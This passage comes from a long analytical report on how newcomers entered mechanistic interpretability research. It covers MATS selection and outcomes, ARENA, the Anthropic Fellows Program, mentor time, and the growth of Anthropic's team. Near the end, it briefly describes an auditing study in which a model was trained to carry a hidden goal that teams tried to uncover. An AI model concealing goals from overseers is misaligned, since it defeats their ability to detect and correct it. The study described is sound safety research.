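| Physics doctoral student | 1 |
| Neuroscience postdoctoral researcher | 1 |
| Former entrepreneur | 1 |
| Total | 33 |

Thirteen of the 33 mentees came from machine-learning degrees or postdoctoral work, and only two came directly from physics or neuroscience. At least for this stream, this is strong evidence against the claim that fellowships mainly retrained scientists from other fields. Most of the people Nanda mentored were already in machine learning, wrote software or had not yet begun a career. Many were still new to interpretability, including five of the eight in his summer 2025 group.

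The list may omit some people's scientific training, because it seems to give each person's latest position. Traders often have degrees in physics or mathematics, and independent researchers could have studied any subject. But even if all three independent researchers, both traders and the entrepreneur had trained as scientists, the total would be only 8 of 33. The undergraduates' subjects are unknown, but a physics undergraduate who moves into interpretability is hardly changing careers.

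MATS's central scoring also put scientists from distant fields at a disadvantage. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula used for experimental research in the summer 2026 cohort, with marks awarded by a language model:

Score = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical skills = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

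Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience bears directly on the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. Two invented applicants, marked out of ten, show how much this matters:

| | Physicist | Machine-learning student |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 9 | 7 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 4 | 8 |
| Software engineering | 6 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 6 |
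| Soft skills | 7 | 7 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 1 |
| Final score | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Without the relevance multiplier, the physicist would score 7.6 and come out ahead. The discount is reasonable if experience in a distant field predicts performance less well, but it makes the first screen harder for career-changers to pass. Roughly 600 of about 2,200 applicants passed that screen.

Physicists who got through may have had better prospects, because mentors in interpretability gave particular weight to mathematics and research skills when ranking the remaining applicants. Across the experimental streams, the mark for machine-learning engineering, which made up half the technical score, didn't help predict whom mentors would rank.

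Nanda ran a separate process that picked some people whom the central one had turned down. Fourteen of his trainees had failed MATS's second stage, but at least one stream still ranked eight of them (57%). Most of those rankings came through Nanda's own process, so they mainly show that his assessments differed from the central screen's results. There are no data yet on how the eight performed.

### Where Nanda's mentees went

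By August 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers over three years. Seven of them (14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and two others led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Seven researchers is a large contribution to a field with so few jobs. The rest include people still studying or finishing papers, so they did not necessarily fail to find work.

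Some of those who succeeded were already experienced when they arrived. Nanda says that Arthur Conmy, one of the seven, who now leads a team under him at Google DeepMind, already had several good interpretability papers. Conmy nonetheless credits Nanda with having added a fair amount.

Joseph Bloom's career shows how difficult it can be to credit any one programme. He studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne. His profile, *Joseph Bloom*, lists the first cohort of ARENA, a training course described below, and independent research on decision transformers, models that choose actions by predicting them as a sequence. An earlier profile he wrote does not mention MATS, but by then he had outside funding, had run ARENA's careers programme and was one of two people maintaining TransformerLens, a widely used tool for examining language models.

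Bloom was one of the 63 MATS scholars in winter 2023–24, with Nanda as his mentor. He wrote SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for other researchers. He then joined the AI Security Institute, where he is now Head of Model Transparency, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*.

Bloom warmly recommends MATS for learning fast and meeting people. But he seems to have been a working interpretability researcher before he joined, and ARENA, his open-source software and his independent funding could all have helped him get the later job. His case also shows a weakness in Nanda's list of backgrounds, because if Bloom is among the 33, Nanda probably counted him as an independent researcher even though he trained in biology.

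### ARENA, Redwood and the Anthropic Fellows Program

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a taught course in London that prepares people for programmes like MATS or for jobs. Its five weeks include an optional week on neural networks, a week on language models and mechanistic interpretability, and a final week for a project. Participants program in pairs and rebuild published results, including sparse autoencoders. Demand has risen much faster than the number of places:

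| ARENA cohort | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 2025 | About 330 | 28 |
| 6.0, September to October 2025 | About 280 | 27 |
| 7.0, January to February 2026 | About 370 | 29 |
| 8.0, May to June 2026 | 571 | 26 finished |

Applicants to ARENA take a coding test and an interview. According to ARENA, the January 2026 group included seven software engineers and seven current or recent doctoral students. The next group was more academic. ARENA reports that 12 of the 26 had doctorates or were working towards them, in fields including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and that many hoped to leave academia. This later group fits the picture of converted scientists much better than Nanda's list does, but it is a single group, and most of them had not yet moved into a new job.

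The January group's average rating of their own interpretability skills rose from 3.7 to 7.0 on a scale of 1 to 10. They guessed that learning the interpretability week's material on their own would have taken 3.2 weeks. These are participants' own impressions at the end of a course they had enjoyed. One person in the later group thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than learning faster.

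Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, had earlier tried a larger experiment, a month-long programme called REMIX. It first ran in the winter of 2022–23 and was planned for 30 to 50 participants. Redwood wanted to see whether a big group could explain the behaviour of small language models in parallel, using its method of causal scrubbing. A researcher using this method proposes which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, then replaces the activations that supposedly don't matter with ones from other inputs. The explanation passes the test if the behaviour survives. Newcomers could use this test to check their own explanations without asking an expert each time. The planned intake doesn't establish how many people took part or where they went afterwards.

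The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to a trial period for a job. Anthropic announced it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. By autumn 2026 it lasted four months, and Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows had taken part and over 65% had published work from the fellowship. The program doesn't require a doctorate or machine learning experience. Anthropic says that physicists and mathematicians have done well in it, but gives no numbers.

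Anthropic selects fellows using references, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, according to its July advertisement (Anthropic, 2026). The weekly pay is about three times the $1,250 that MATS was offering in August 2026. Staff propose projects and fellows choose among them. In one project, the fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey to release open-source tools for tracing circuits.

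Anthropic's placement figures measure different things. In January 2026 the company wrote that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. The July advertisement gave a range of 25 to 50%, depending on the cohort, and by autumn over 35% of past fellows had joined. The figures are consistent, but they cover every subject in the programme, which by then included security and economics, so the share who went into interpretability is unknown.

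### Selection and training

A high placement rate could mean that a programme trains people well or that it picks people who would have succeeded anyway. In ARENA's June 2026 cohort, six of the 26 participants finished with full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began, so the course did not lead to those jobs. Two other participants were in hiring processes that had come about through their time at ARENA, which is better evidence of an effect.

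MATS has a similar problem. At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, it asked scholars what they would most likely have done without the programme. About 24% said they would have done alignment research independently, and another 13% said they would have done it with a different mentor. More than a third of the cohort therefore expected to be in the field that winter anyway, though perhaps with less success.

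Surveys add a second selection effect, because successful alumni have more reason to answer. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes replied, 46% of the total. Richards reports that 78% of them were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. That is 56 of roughly 157 alumni, so the true share would be 36% if no non-respondents worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. By August 2026 MATS put the share at 80%, which is within that range.

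MATS published results from a later survey, in 2025, of what alumni thought the programme had done for them. They mentioned improved skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. According to the accompanying commentary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together. The employment figures are also hard to use. In one cohort, 94% of respondents were listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier laboratory, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain errors.

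MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts' records, examined whether applications predict performance. In three cohorts, the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test were a good predictor of admission, with a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscoring a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, the scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings, and MATS (2026) recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

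The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than it looks because only admitted people received ratings, though the recommendation may still be right. Suppose a programme admits anyone whose marks for coding and research, each out of ten, add up to at least 12. Someone with 4 for coding needs at least 8 for research, while someone with 9 for coding needs only 3, so admitted people who code poorly will tend to be strong researchers. Coding skill could then seem useless even if both skills mattered equally, and a programme that dropped the coding test might admit people who are weak at both.

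The best way to separate the effects of selection from those of training would be to compare people who just got in with similar people who just missed. None of these programmes has published such a comparison. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 more people on a waiting list, so it could attempt one fairly easily by asking both groups a few years later what they were doing. The comparison would be harder for Nanda's stream, because the people he turns down after the online phase have already had five weeks of training and sometimes his help with a paper.

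A before-and-after count is easier but less informative. The organisers of an introductory AI safety course estimated that 18 of its 342 participants worked in the field when they were accepted, and that 123 did by early 2024. Subtracting the 18 avoids ARENA's problem of counting jobs people already had, but it doesn't exclude people who took the course because they had already decided to change careers.

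About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants, 569 people, had applied before, and they did better than first-time applicants. They may have learned from the earlier attempt, but MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* points out that people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again.

### The cost in mentors' time

Funding is fairly easy to measure. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA. Mentors' time is harder to measure, and it matters more because few people can supervise interpretability research and most of them have their own research to do. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of MATS's mentors said taking another scholar would have slowed their own projects.

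Scholars in that cohort reported an average of three hours a week of communication with their mentors, though the median was two. At that average, 63 scholars over ten weeks comes to 1,890 hours, about one person's working year. This somewhat overstates the time mentors spent, because a meeting with several scholars counts once for each of them.

MATS also asked mentors how much money they would have accepted in place of their research manager's help, and how many hours that help had saved. Among those who reported saving any time, the answers implied an average value of $690 an hour. At that rate, the 1,890 hours would be worth about $1.3 million, compared with about $760,000 for ten weeks of stipends. The comparison is very rough because few mentors answered and the valuation is hypothetical, but it suggests that mentors' time could be worth more than scholars' stipends without the difference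 appearing in a programme's accounts.

Nanda's arrangement takes comparatively little of his time. He meets four pairs for an hour and a half each per week, which comes to six hours a week, or 72 over the research phase. Each pair gets 18 hours of meetings to help it produce a paper. These figures exclude messages, reading drafts, judging applications and the online phase. The cohorts also overlap, as the online phase for summer 2026 ran from 2 February to 6 March, while the previous group was still in Berkeley. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS participants, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*.

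Mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme gave it 8.2 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend mentoring there. Slightly more mentors than expected said they had helped new researchers, but far fewer than expected said the programme had advanced their own research agenda. MATS attributed this shortfall mainly to first-time mentors hoping for too much from ten weeks.

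## Why newcomers could do research within months

MATS fellows work with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks before any extension. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that this kind of weekly supervision often gets newcomers to a top conference paper in three or four months. Nanda himself advanced quickly. In his second interview there, Rob Wiblin introduced him as a 26-year-old who had been in the field for about four years and was leading a team at Google DeepMind.

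Researchers have suggested several causes of this short ramp-up time, the time between a person's first serious work in the field and their own first research result. Much of the evidence comes from Nanda, who taught many of the newcomers and wrote the guides they used. He knows the subject well but has also spent years encouraging people to join the field.

### A short literature and little mathematics

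Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability "a very shallow field", meaning that a person needs few concepts to follow the latest papers. It also requires little mathematics. Linear algebra matters most, followed by the basics of probability, information theory and multivariable calculus, and Nanda says he has hardly used any other mathematics. In a guide to the prerequisites, Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required".

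Wiblin asked whether this was easy for Nanda to say because he had excelled at mathematics olympiads. Nanda conceded that it helps to be smart and to pick up abstract ideas quickly, but thought people could develop that ability in many subjects. The field therefore requires little prior knowledge, but it can still be difficult. Physicists who already think in vectors have a head start on the most important part.

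The reading list was also short because it left out earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that popular tutorials began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the older field of getting computers to handle human language, had been publishing studies of the insides of language networks since 2016. Skipping those studies saved newcomers time at first but caused problems for some of them later.

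### Small models and experiments that take minutes

A newcomer doesn't have to train a model, because companies and universities have released many that anyone can download. Newcomers usually start with OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights and takes up a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes per weight. It runs in Google Colab, a free service for running code in a web browser. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a much larger model, with 530 billion weights, which needs about a terabyte of memory spread over many chips.

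Activation patching, a standard technique, shows how quick an experiment can be. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower sentence, then runs the Colosseum sentence with those activations swapped in at one layer and one token. If the answer changes to "Paris", those activations carry information about the city. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so testing every layer at every token of an eight-token sentence takes 96 short runs. In his first guide, Nanda told readers to expect simple experiments on small models to take minutes, where ordinary machine learning might take hours or days.

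Researchers mostly used small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that, among those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. They didn't separate newcomers from experienced researchers. They considered the figure a problem, because much better open models were available by then and researchers seemed to be avoiding them for engineering reasons. Results that a newcomer gets quickly on a weak model may not hold for stronger models.

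### Free tools and lists of problems

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, where he had used better software than he could find outside. He says on the TransformerLens page that there were excellent free programs for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. He modelled the library on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. TransformerLens lets a researcher save any activation in a model, then edit, remove or replace it as the model runs. By 2026 the library could load more than 9,000 open models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, still describes it as a key practical tool.

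NNsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, does a similar job with larger models. In one of their examples, the user gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10, which can make the model answer "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code. Adding `remote=True` sends the same experiment to a shared service that keeps large models loaded, so the user doesn't need the hardware. *eDIF* (2025) notes that most of the free tools are built for researchers who run the model themselves. The eDIF project set out to build a European version of the service.

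The tools also have drawbacks. TransformerLens traditionally rebuilt each type of model in its own code, which gave every model the same layout, but the numbers could differ slightly from the original's (Dumas, 2025). NNsight runs the original model, so its numbers are exact, but the names of the parts vary from model to model. Clément Dumas, who was at MATS, wrote *nnterp*, a small free library that adds consistent names to NNsight. The third version of TransformerLens now keeps the original weights by default.

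Newcomers working on sparse autoencoders could avoid nearly all the engineering that had occupied Anthropic's team. Joseph Bloom's library, SAELens, took over the autoencoder functions that had been in TransformerLens. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Neuronpedia is an open repository for viewing what activates an autoencoder's features. Newcomers can look up a feature there before writing any code.

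The TransformerLens page has a gallery of research done with the library, including a study by Jett Janiak and Stefan Heimersheim, the astronomer who moved into interpretability, of how a four-layer model completes Python documentation. The gallery is good evidence that people who switched fields used the library, but nobody knows how long the same projects would have taken without it, so it is hard to measure how much time the tools saved.

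Nanda also published a list of 200 open problems, graded by difficulty. He told beginners to choose from the two easiest grades, since a problem that looks easy to a newcomer usually isn't. He also suggested picking five favourites, spending a day or two on each and continuing with the best. He wrote a version of his guide for a weekend hackathon. The list helped because finding a good problem is what beginners do worst in research. It was most useful when very few people worked in the field. The TransformerLens page still gives a shortage of people as the usual reason nobody has tried an idea, but that explanation was better in 2022 than it is now.

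### Coding help from language models

By 2025 newcomers could also have a language model write most of their code. Nanda noticed a striking improvement in his MATS scholars between two cohorts about six months apart, and credited a good part of it to better models. Other things could have changed too, such as the number of strong applicants and his own skill as a mentor. Coding help also can't explain why some people entered quickly in 2022, when the models were much worse.

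His advice about using a model to write code has exceptions. He says someone learning a new library should first try writing the code unaided, and use the model when stuck. If a model wrote the code for an important experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing, in case the result came from a bug.

### Nanda's plan of September 2025

Nanda's updated guide assumes that the reader knows some Python and introductory machine learning. It allows at most one month for the basics, by which he means about 200 working hours. In that time the reader revises linear algebra, programs a small transformer from scratch, works through some of the ARENA course's tutorials and reads at least one paper closely. They should learn four techniques well enough to program them:

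- activation patching
- linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's activations contain some piece of information
- using a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained
- finding the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature

After a month, the reader moves on whether or not they feel ready. Nanda has seen academics in particular spend months reading before writing any code.

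The next two to four weeks are for small projects of one to five days each. Most repeat a published result and extend it a little. One suggested project takes the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, and tests it on a model that nobody has tried. The projects are for practice, and most won't produce a useful result. Newcomers should try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and should spend at least an hour after each project reviewing what went wrong.

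Longer projects then proceed in sprints of one or two weeks. By default, the researcher drops the project at the end of each sprint, continuing only if it is unusually promising. Someone who spent a full month on the basics, four weeks on small projects and two weeks on one sprint would have something to show after about ten weeks of full-time work if that sprint succeeded, though Nanda expects many to fail. At ten hours a week, the basics alone would take 20 weeks.

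His guides from 2022 and 2023 had much the same philosophy but fewer deadlines:

| | 2022–23 guides | September 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the basics | No fixed limit; at least a third of it spent on code | One month at most |
| When to move on | After understanding about 80% of the tutorial solutions | When the month is up |
| Models to study | GPT-2 and toy language models of one to four layers | GPT-2 Small for exercises, then newer families such as Qwen3 |
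| Largest practical model | About 7 billion weights | 405 billion, through NNsight's shared service |
| Help with code | Copying from example notebooks | Language models |
| Typical first problem | A small circuit or a network trained on arithmetic | Refusal, detecting false statements, or a model with a secret word |

The early guides mention ChatGPT only as a way to get help with a plotting library. By 2025 Nanda was recommending language models for explaining papers, setting exercises and criticising the reader's ideas. He suggests presenting the work as somebody else's, because the models' feedback on the reader's own work is too polite.

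### Making a model happier

One exercise in the 2025 plan is to build a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Anthropic's team compared this method with autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a beginner can try it on GPT-2 Small.

1. Ask a larger language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run GPT-2 Small on all 64 and save each token's residual stream at a middle layer, a list of 768 numbers in this model. Leave out each prompt's first token, which often has abnormally large activations.
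3. Average the lists for the happy prompts, average those for the sad prompts, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. Give the model some new prompts. As it writes, replace the residual stream x at the same layer with x + αv, where α sets the strength.
5. Ask the larger model to rate how happy each reply seems, and compare the ratings with those for α = 0.

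In an example with three numbers, if the happy average is (2, 1, 0) and the sad average is (0, 1, 1), then v is (2, 0, −1). With α at 0.5, an activation of (1, 3, 2) becomes (2, 3, 1.5). The second number doesn't change because the happy and sad averages have the same second number.

Subtracting one average from the other removes much of what the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being in English, but not the accidental differences between them. If the happy prompts were mostly about holidays, the vector would push the model towards holidays as well as happiness.

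Nanda warns that the choice of α matters a great deal. A small value may do nothing, while a very large one can turn the replies into nonsense, so the beginner should read the replies as well as the ratings. A careful beginner would also repeat the test with a random vector of the same length. None of this involves training a model, and it covers most of the routine steps in a steering experiment: making a dataset, recording activations, changing them and measuring the effect.

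### Quick skills and slow judgement

Nanda sorts research skills by how soon people find out whether they have done something well. Someone who writes an experiment knows within minutes or hours whether it runs. Feedback takes days for explaining a result clearly, weeks for deciding when to abandon a project, and months or longer for coming up with good research ideas.

Having good ideas is the core of what researchers call taste. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah explains that taste develops slowly because testing an idea often takes months, so researchers learn how good their choices were only a few times a year. Nanda thinks a beginner who is exploring should make a new plot every few minutes. One plot every five minutes gives 96 results in an eight-hour day, while testing 96 ideas at three months each would take 24 years.

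Newcomers could publish within months because they relied on other people for this judgement. Nanda advises them to take their first problems from a mentor, a list or an existing paper, and to develop research taste later. A mentor can also tell them when to give up, which he considers one of the most valuable things he does for his scholars. A first paper after four months is therefore good evidence that someone can carry out research, but much weaker evidence that they can choose what to research. He also says that beginners often become confident in their ideas well before those ideas are good.

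Experience in another science helps less with research taste than with mathematics. Nanda thinks taste often transfers poorly between fields and can bring bad habits, so people who switch should expect to relearn some of their instincts. Adam Jermyn's failed attempt to explain tiny digit-recognition networks may be an example.

Established researchers get things wrong too. Nanda supervised *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which examined how tiny networks learn a kind of abstract arithmetic and supported one of his hypotheses. A second paper found that its explanation had missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both papers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he thinks he believes the third.

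### Whether entry was unusually fast

Nanda says it is "unusually easy" to teach oneself mechanistic interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that the field has better teaching materials than newer areas of AI safety such as control. This comparison is an experienced teacher's opinion, and he gave no ramp-up times for control, any other area, or doctoral students in machine learning. He also made a similar point about learning by doing, which he thought applied to much of machine learning.

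MATS allows a rough comparison between subjects because it gives scholars in all of them the same amount of time. About half of the winter 2023–24 presentations involved interpretability. If the same share applied to the 56 scholars whom mentors assessed, about 29 of them worked on it. Mentors thought 43 of the 56 could lead a top conference paper within a year. Even if all 29 interpretability scholars were in that group, about 14 others in it worked on something else. The mentors' forecasts are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that fast entry was unique to interpretability.

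It would be unfair to compare Nanda's three or four months with the years a doctorate takes, because doctoral students can publish long before they finish. His figure also leaves out the application task and online training that came before his MATS research phase, and some participants had done interpretability before. A fair test would compare people with similar skills and measure the time from their first serious work to the same kind of result.

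Saphra and Wiegreffe note that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers. Someone can finish a forum post much sooner than a reviewed paper, so the field's publishing habits would have made entry look faster even if people learned no more quickly. There is good evidence that selected people with good mentors could start doing research within months. Entry was plausibly faster than in neighbouring fields, particularly those whose experiments require training large models, but nobody quoted here has measured this.

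### Popular topics that outlasted their usefulness

People who learn from the same few guides tend to work on the same few topics. In his 2025 plan, Nanda warns newcomers about three fads. One is explaining small networks trained on arithmetic, the work he became known for. He had recommended such projects in his hackathon guide as the most likely to reach a satisfying conclusion. By 2025 he thought researchers had learned the main lesson, that people can sometimes fully explain these networks, and he doubted that further details would apply to real models.

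Researchers also looked for circuits by patching one component after another. They could find the parts responsible for a task but often didn't know what to do next, because the parts rarely had one clear meaning.

The third fad, which Nanda thought was nearly over, is the incremental sparse-autoencoder paper. Such papers, including some of his own, slightly improve the design, show that an autoencoder can be applied to something, or try one on a new task to see what happens. He thinks they made sense while autoencoders looked as if they might transform the field. By September 2025 he had concluded that autoencoders wouldn't, a view connected with his DeepMind team's change of direction. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already noticed the rush, and list 11 follow-ups to Anthropic's October 2023 paper, all dated 2024.

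Nanda still recommends autoencoders for exploring a model when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, and he encourages methods that differ substantially from the existing ones. He also admits that calling this work a fad is controversial. Fads did less harm to beginners than to the field, since a person can learn to run experiments on an overstudied subject. Nanda tells people not to worry about novelty in their first projects, but a lack of it becomes a problem when they turn those projects into papers.

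### Rediscovering older work

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers often reinvented methods from NLP. The NLP community had an interpretability workshop by 2018 and an interpretability track at its main conference by 2020. Its members had already trained probes, studied single neurons and traced behaviour to particular parts of a model. For example, Nanda's early guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

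Newcomers also missed warnings from earlier research. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a high score could be weak evidence about the model. Sparse autoencoders later had much the same problem with random networks. Anyone who knew the earlier finding would have had a reason to test them on random networks from the start.

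Quick entry doesn't fully explain the gap in the reading list. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuits from the methods then common for image models, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most. The approach was new for those models. In 2021 the circuits researchers moved to language without engaging the people already working on it. So the gap began with the field's founders, and later guides passed it on. MATS, which Saphra and Wiegreffe call a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning, brought in many who had no reason to know about the gap.

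*Unboxing the Black Box* reports the usual reply, that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than the older work. This is partly right. NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), while Anthropic's team explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Explaining one circuit better doesn't excuse missing an earlier version of the method, but Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the work was an advance and that it excited NLP researchers. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

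The two communities have since moved closer together. In his 2025 plan, Nanda tells readers to check whether someone has already done their project, and to use language models for the search. He lists linear probes among the essential techniques, and told 80,000 Hours that they are much older than mechanistic interpretability. He considers them a highly competitive way to monitor commercial models cheaply, and finds it a little embarrassing that such an old method is among the most useful.

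### Weak baselines

A newcomer who doesn't know the older methods can't compare a new one with them. Nanda lists as a common mistake showing that a technique gets decent results without showing that it beats the obvious alternative. For a steering vector, the alternative is to tell the model in its prompt to behave differently. People may also spend weeks tuning their own method but only an afternoon tuning the one they compare it with.

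His example is RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors said it depended on a meaningful steering vector, but follow-up work found that a random vector worked just as well, because any large enough vector broke the model. The beginner's control in the happiness exercise would have revealed this.

Control experiments should be easier to run on small models, since running a random vector through GPT-2 Small takes minutes. It is harder to know which comparison a sceptic would ask for, and people learn that from the literature and from mentors.

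Researchers have begun to set up fairer contests. In one study, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, some with sparse autoencoders and some without. Teams with interpretability tools came first and third, and a team that could not look inside the model came second. Nanda admires the design but calls the result ambiguous. The winning team's member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, and with so few teams, one quick researcher could have decided the order.

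## How Anthropic's team grew from 2021

Anthropic had employees by January 2021. Chris Olah's interpretability team published its first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, that December. Anthropic first gave the team's size in April 2024, when it had 17 members.

### Headcount and departures

In the April 2024 note that put the whole field at perhaps 50 full-time jobs, Anthropic also said it had hired ten people for the team in 2023 and was still hiring. If all ten stayed, at most seven of the team's 17 members had joined before 2023. That maximum would be lower if anyone hired in 2024 had already started, and could be higher if some of the ten had left.

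Seven understates the size of the team at the end of 2022, because the April 2024 count leaves out everyone who had gone by then. Neel Nanda had joined after a Cambridge degree and several research internships, but he was working independently by February 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. Nelson Elhage moved to Anthropic's pretraining team at some point. If three people who were on the team at the end of 2022 had left by April 2024, the team would have grown from ten members to 17, an increase of 70%, whereas growth from seven to 17 would have more than doubled it.

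The team had 18 members in May 2024, when it published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and it expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. Later figures are much less useful. McAleese's figure of 40 people for 2025 does not seem to be limited to this team. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a page online by January 2026, the company wrote that it was adding research engineers and scientists but gave no total. The team was probably well above 18 by then, though no first-hand source shows by how much.

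### The time between papers

Judging by the dates of its main papers, the team seems to have started slowly and then progressed rapidly. The shorter notes it published between papers fill in some of the gaps in this record.

| Date | Event | Months since previous event | Months since *Zoom In* |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | *Zoom In* | – | 0 |
| December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | 21 | 21 |
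| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | 9 | 30 |
| May 2023 | Note on dictionary learning | 8 | 38 |
| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | 5 | 43 |
| January 2024 | Notes on features in much larger models | 3 | 46 |
| April 2024 | Team of 17 reported | 3 | 49 |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 1 | 50 |

The research programme took 49 months to grow from *Zoom In* to the team of 17, but Olah began it at OpenAI with a different group. Counting from January 2021 gives 39 months.

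The papers on toy models and on sparse autoencoders came out 13 months apart, but Anthropic had people working on the new method well before the second paper. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), seven people described using dictionary learning to attack superposition. One of them, Joshua Batson, had joined only that March, so the seven couldn't all have been on the team together before then.

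A paper published in October shows that its authors were working together by then, but they could have started one month or two years earlier. The team can't have formed before its last member joined, so that date sets the earlier limit. For these seven, the range is two months, but it can seldom be narrowed that far because researchers rarely publish their starting dates.

The 13 months also include work that had little to do with recruiting, such as Adam Jermyn and colleagues' abandoned project on digit-recognition networks. The team had also tried to train language models whose neurons each had one meaning. Anthropic said in January 2024 that the team had given this approach lower priority because of a counterexample. A larger team might have ruled out both ideas sooner, but might equally have spent the time on more ideas that failed.

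*Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out seven months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the research was again ahead of publication. By January 2024, four months before the paper came out, the team had moved from a one-layer language model to an eight-layer one and had preliminary features from models with billions of weights. Some of these features responded to the same concept in several languages.

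It is therefore hard to give a single team formation time, meaning the time from a team's first member to a stable group with its own published results. The team had published results within a year, but it may not have been stable even by mid-2023, about 30 months after the company started, when Anthropic was still planning to slow its hiring to let the team settle.

### What Anthropic wanted from scientists

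That plan appeared in *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job advertisement Anthropic first posted in early July 2023. The company wanted people with a strong record of scientific research in any field who had also done some work on interpretability. It called only Python a requirement and encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every qualification.

Anthropic accepted a background in any science, so it could consider astronomers and biologists as well as computer scientists. But it also asked for some interpretability work, which excluded most of them unless they had done a project before applying. Jermyn was close to the ideal candidate because he had researched stars for years and then run his own toy-model experiments. The engineers Anthropic sought after its October results needed only an interest in the subject, presumably because they would join projects that other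 people had already chosen.

Everyone on the team, scientists included, wrote code, ran experiments and interpreted the results. Anthropic also wanted people who liked writing up their work, even when an experiment had found nothing. It offered $280,000 to $600,000 a year plus shares, and based each person's pay partly on their performance in interviews or a work trial.

Anthropic expected to hire a few people over two or three months and then slow down "while the team settles". The slowdown may have been brief or may never have happened. Ten people were hired in 2023, but that total doesn't show whether hiring stopped for a few months in the autumn, and at least one of them, Batson, joined before the advertisement appeared. By the following April, the company was planning substantial growth.

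The basic criteria hardly changed. In the *Research Scientist, Interpretability* listing online by January 2026, Anthropic again looked for a track record in any science, some interpretability work and knowledge of Python. In 2023 applicants could choose San Francisco, London, New York or Seattle, or work largely from home, but the later job was in San Francisco, with remote work only for exceptional candidates. The top of the salary range had fallen to $560,000 and the bottom had risen to $315,000.

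### Three subteams and their leaders

A group of seven can usually organise itself by talking. If every member needs to keep up with every other, seven people have 21 working relationships to maintain, while 17 people have 136. Splitting the 17 into groups of six, six and five leaves 40 relationships within the groups, but someone then has to keep the groups in touch.

Anthropic had divided its interpretability team into subteams by early 2024. The job listing *Team Manager, Interpretability*, which was online by April, described three subteams, and the company's April update named the main teams as dictionary learning, attention and circuits. With 17 people in total, each subteam would have had five or six members on average.

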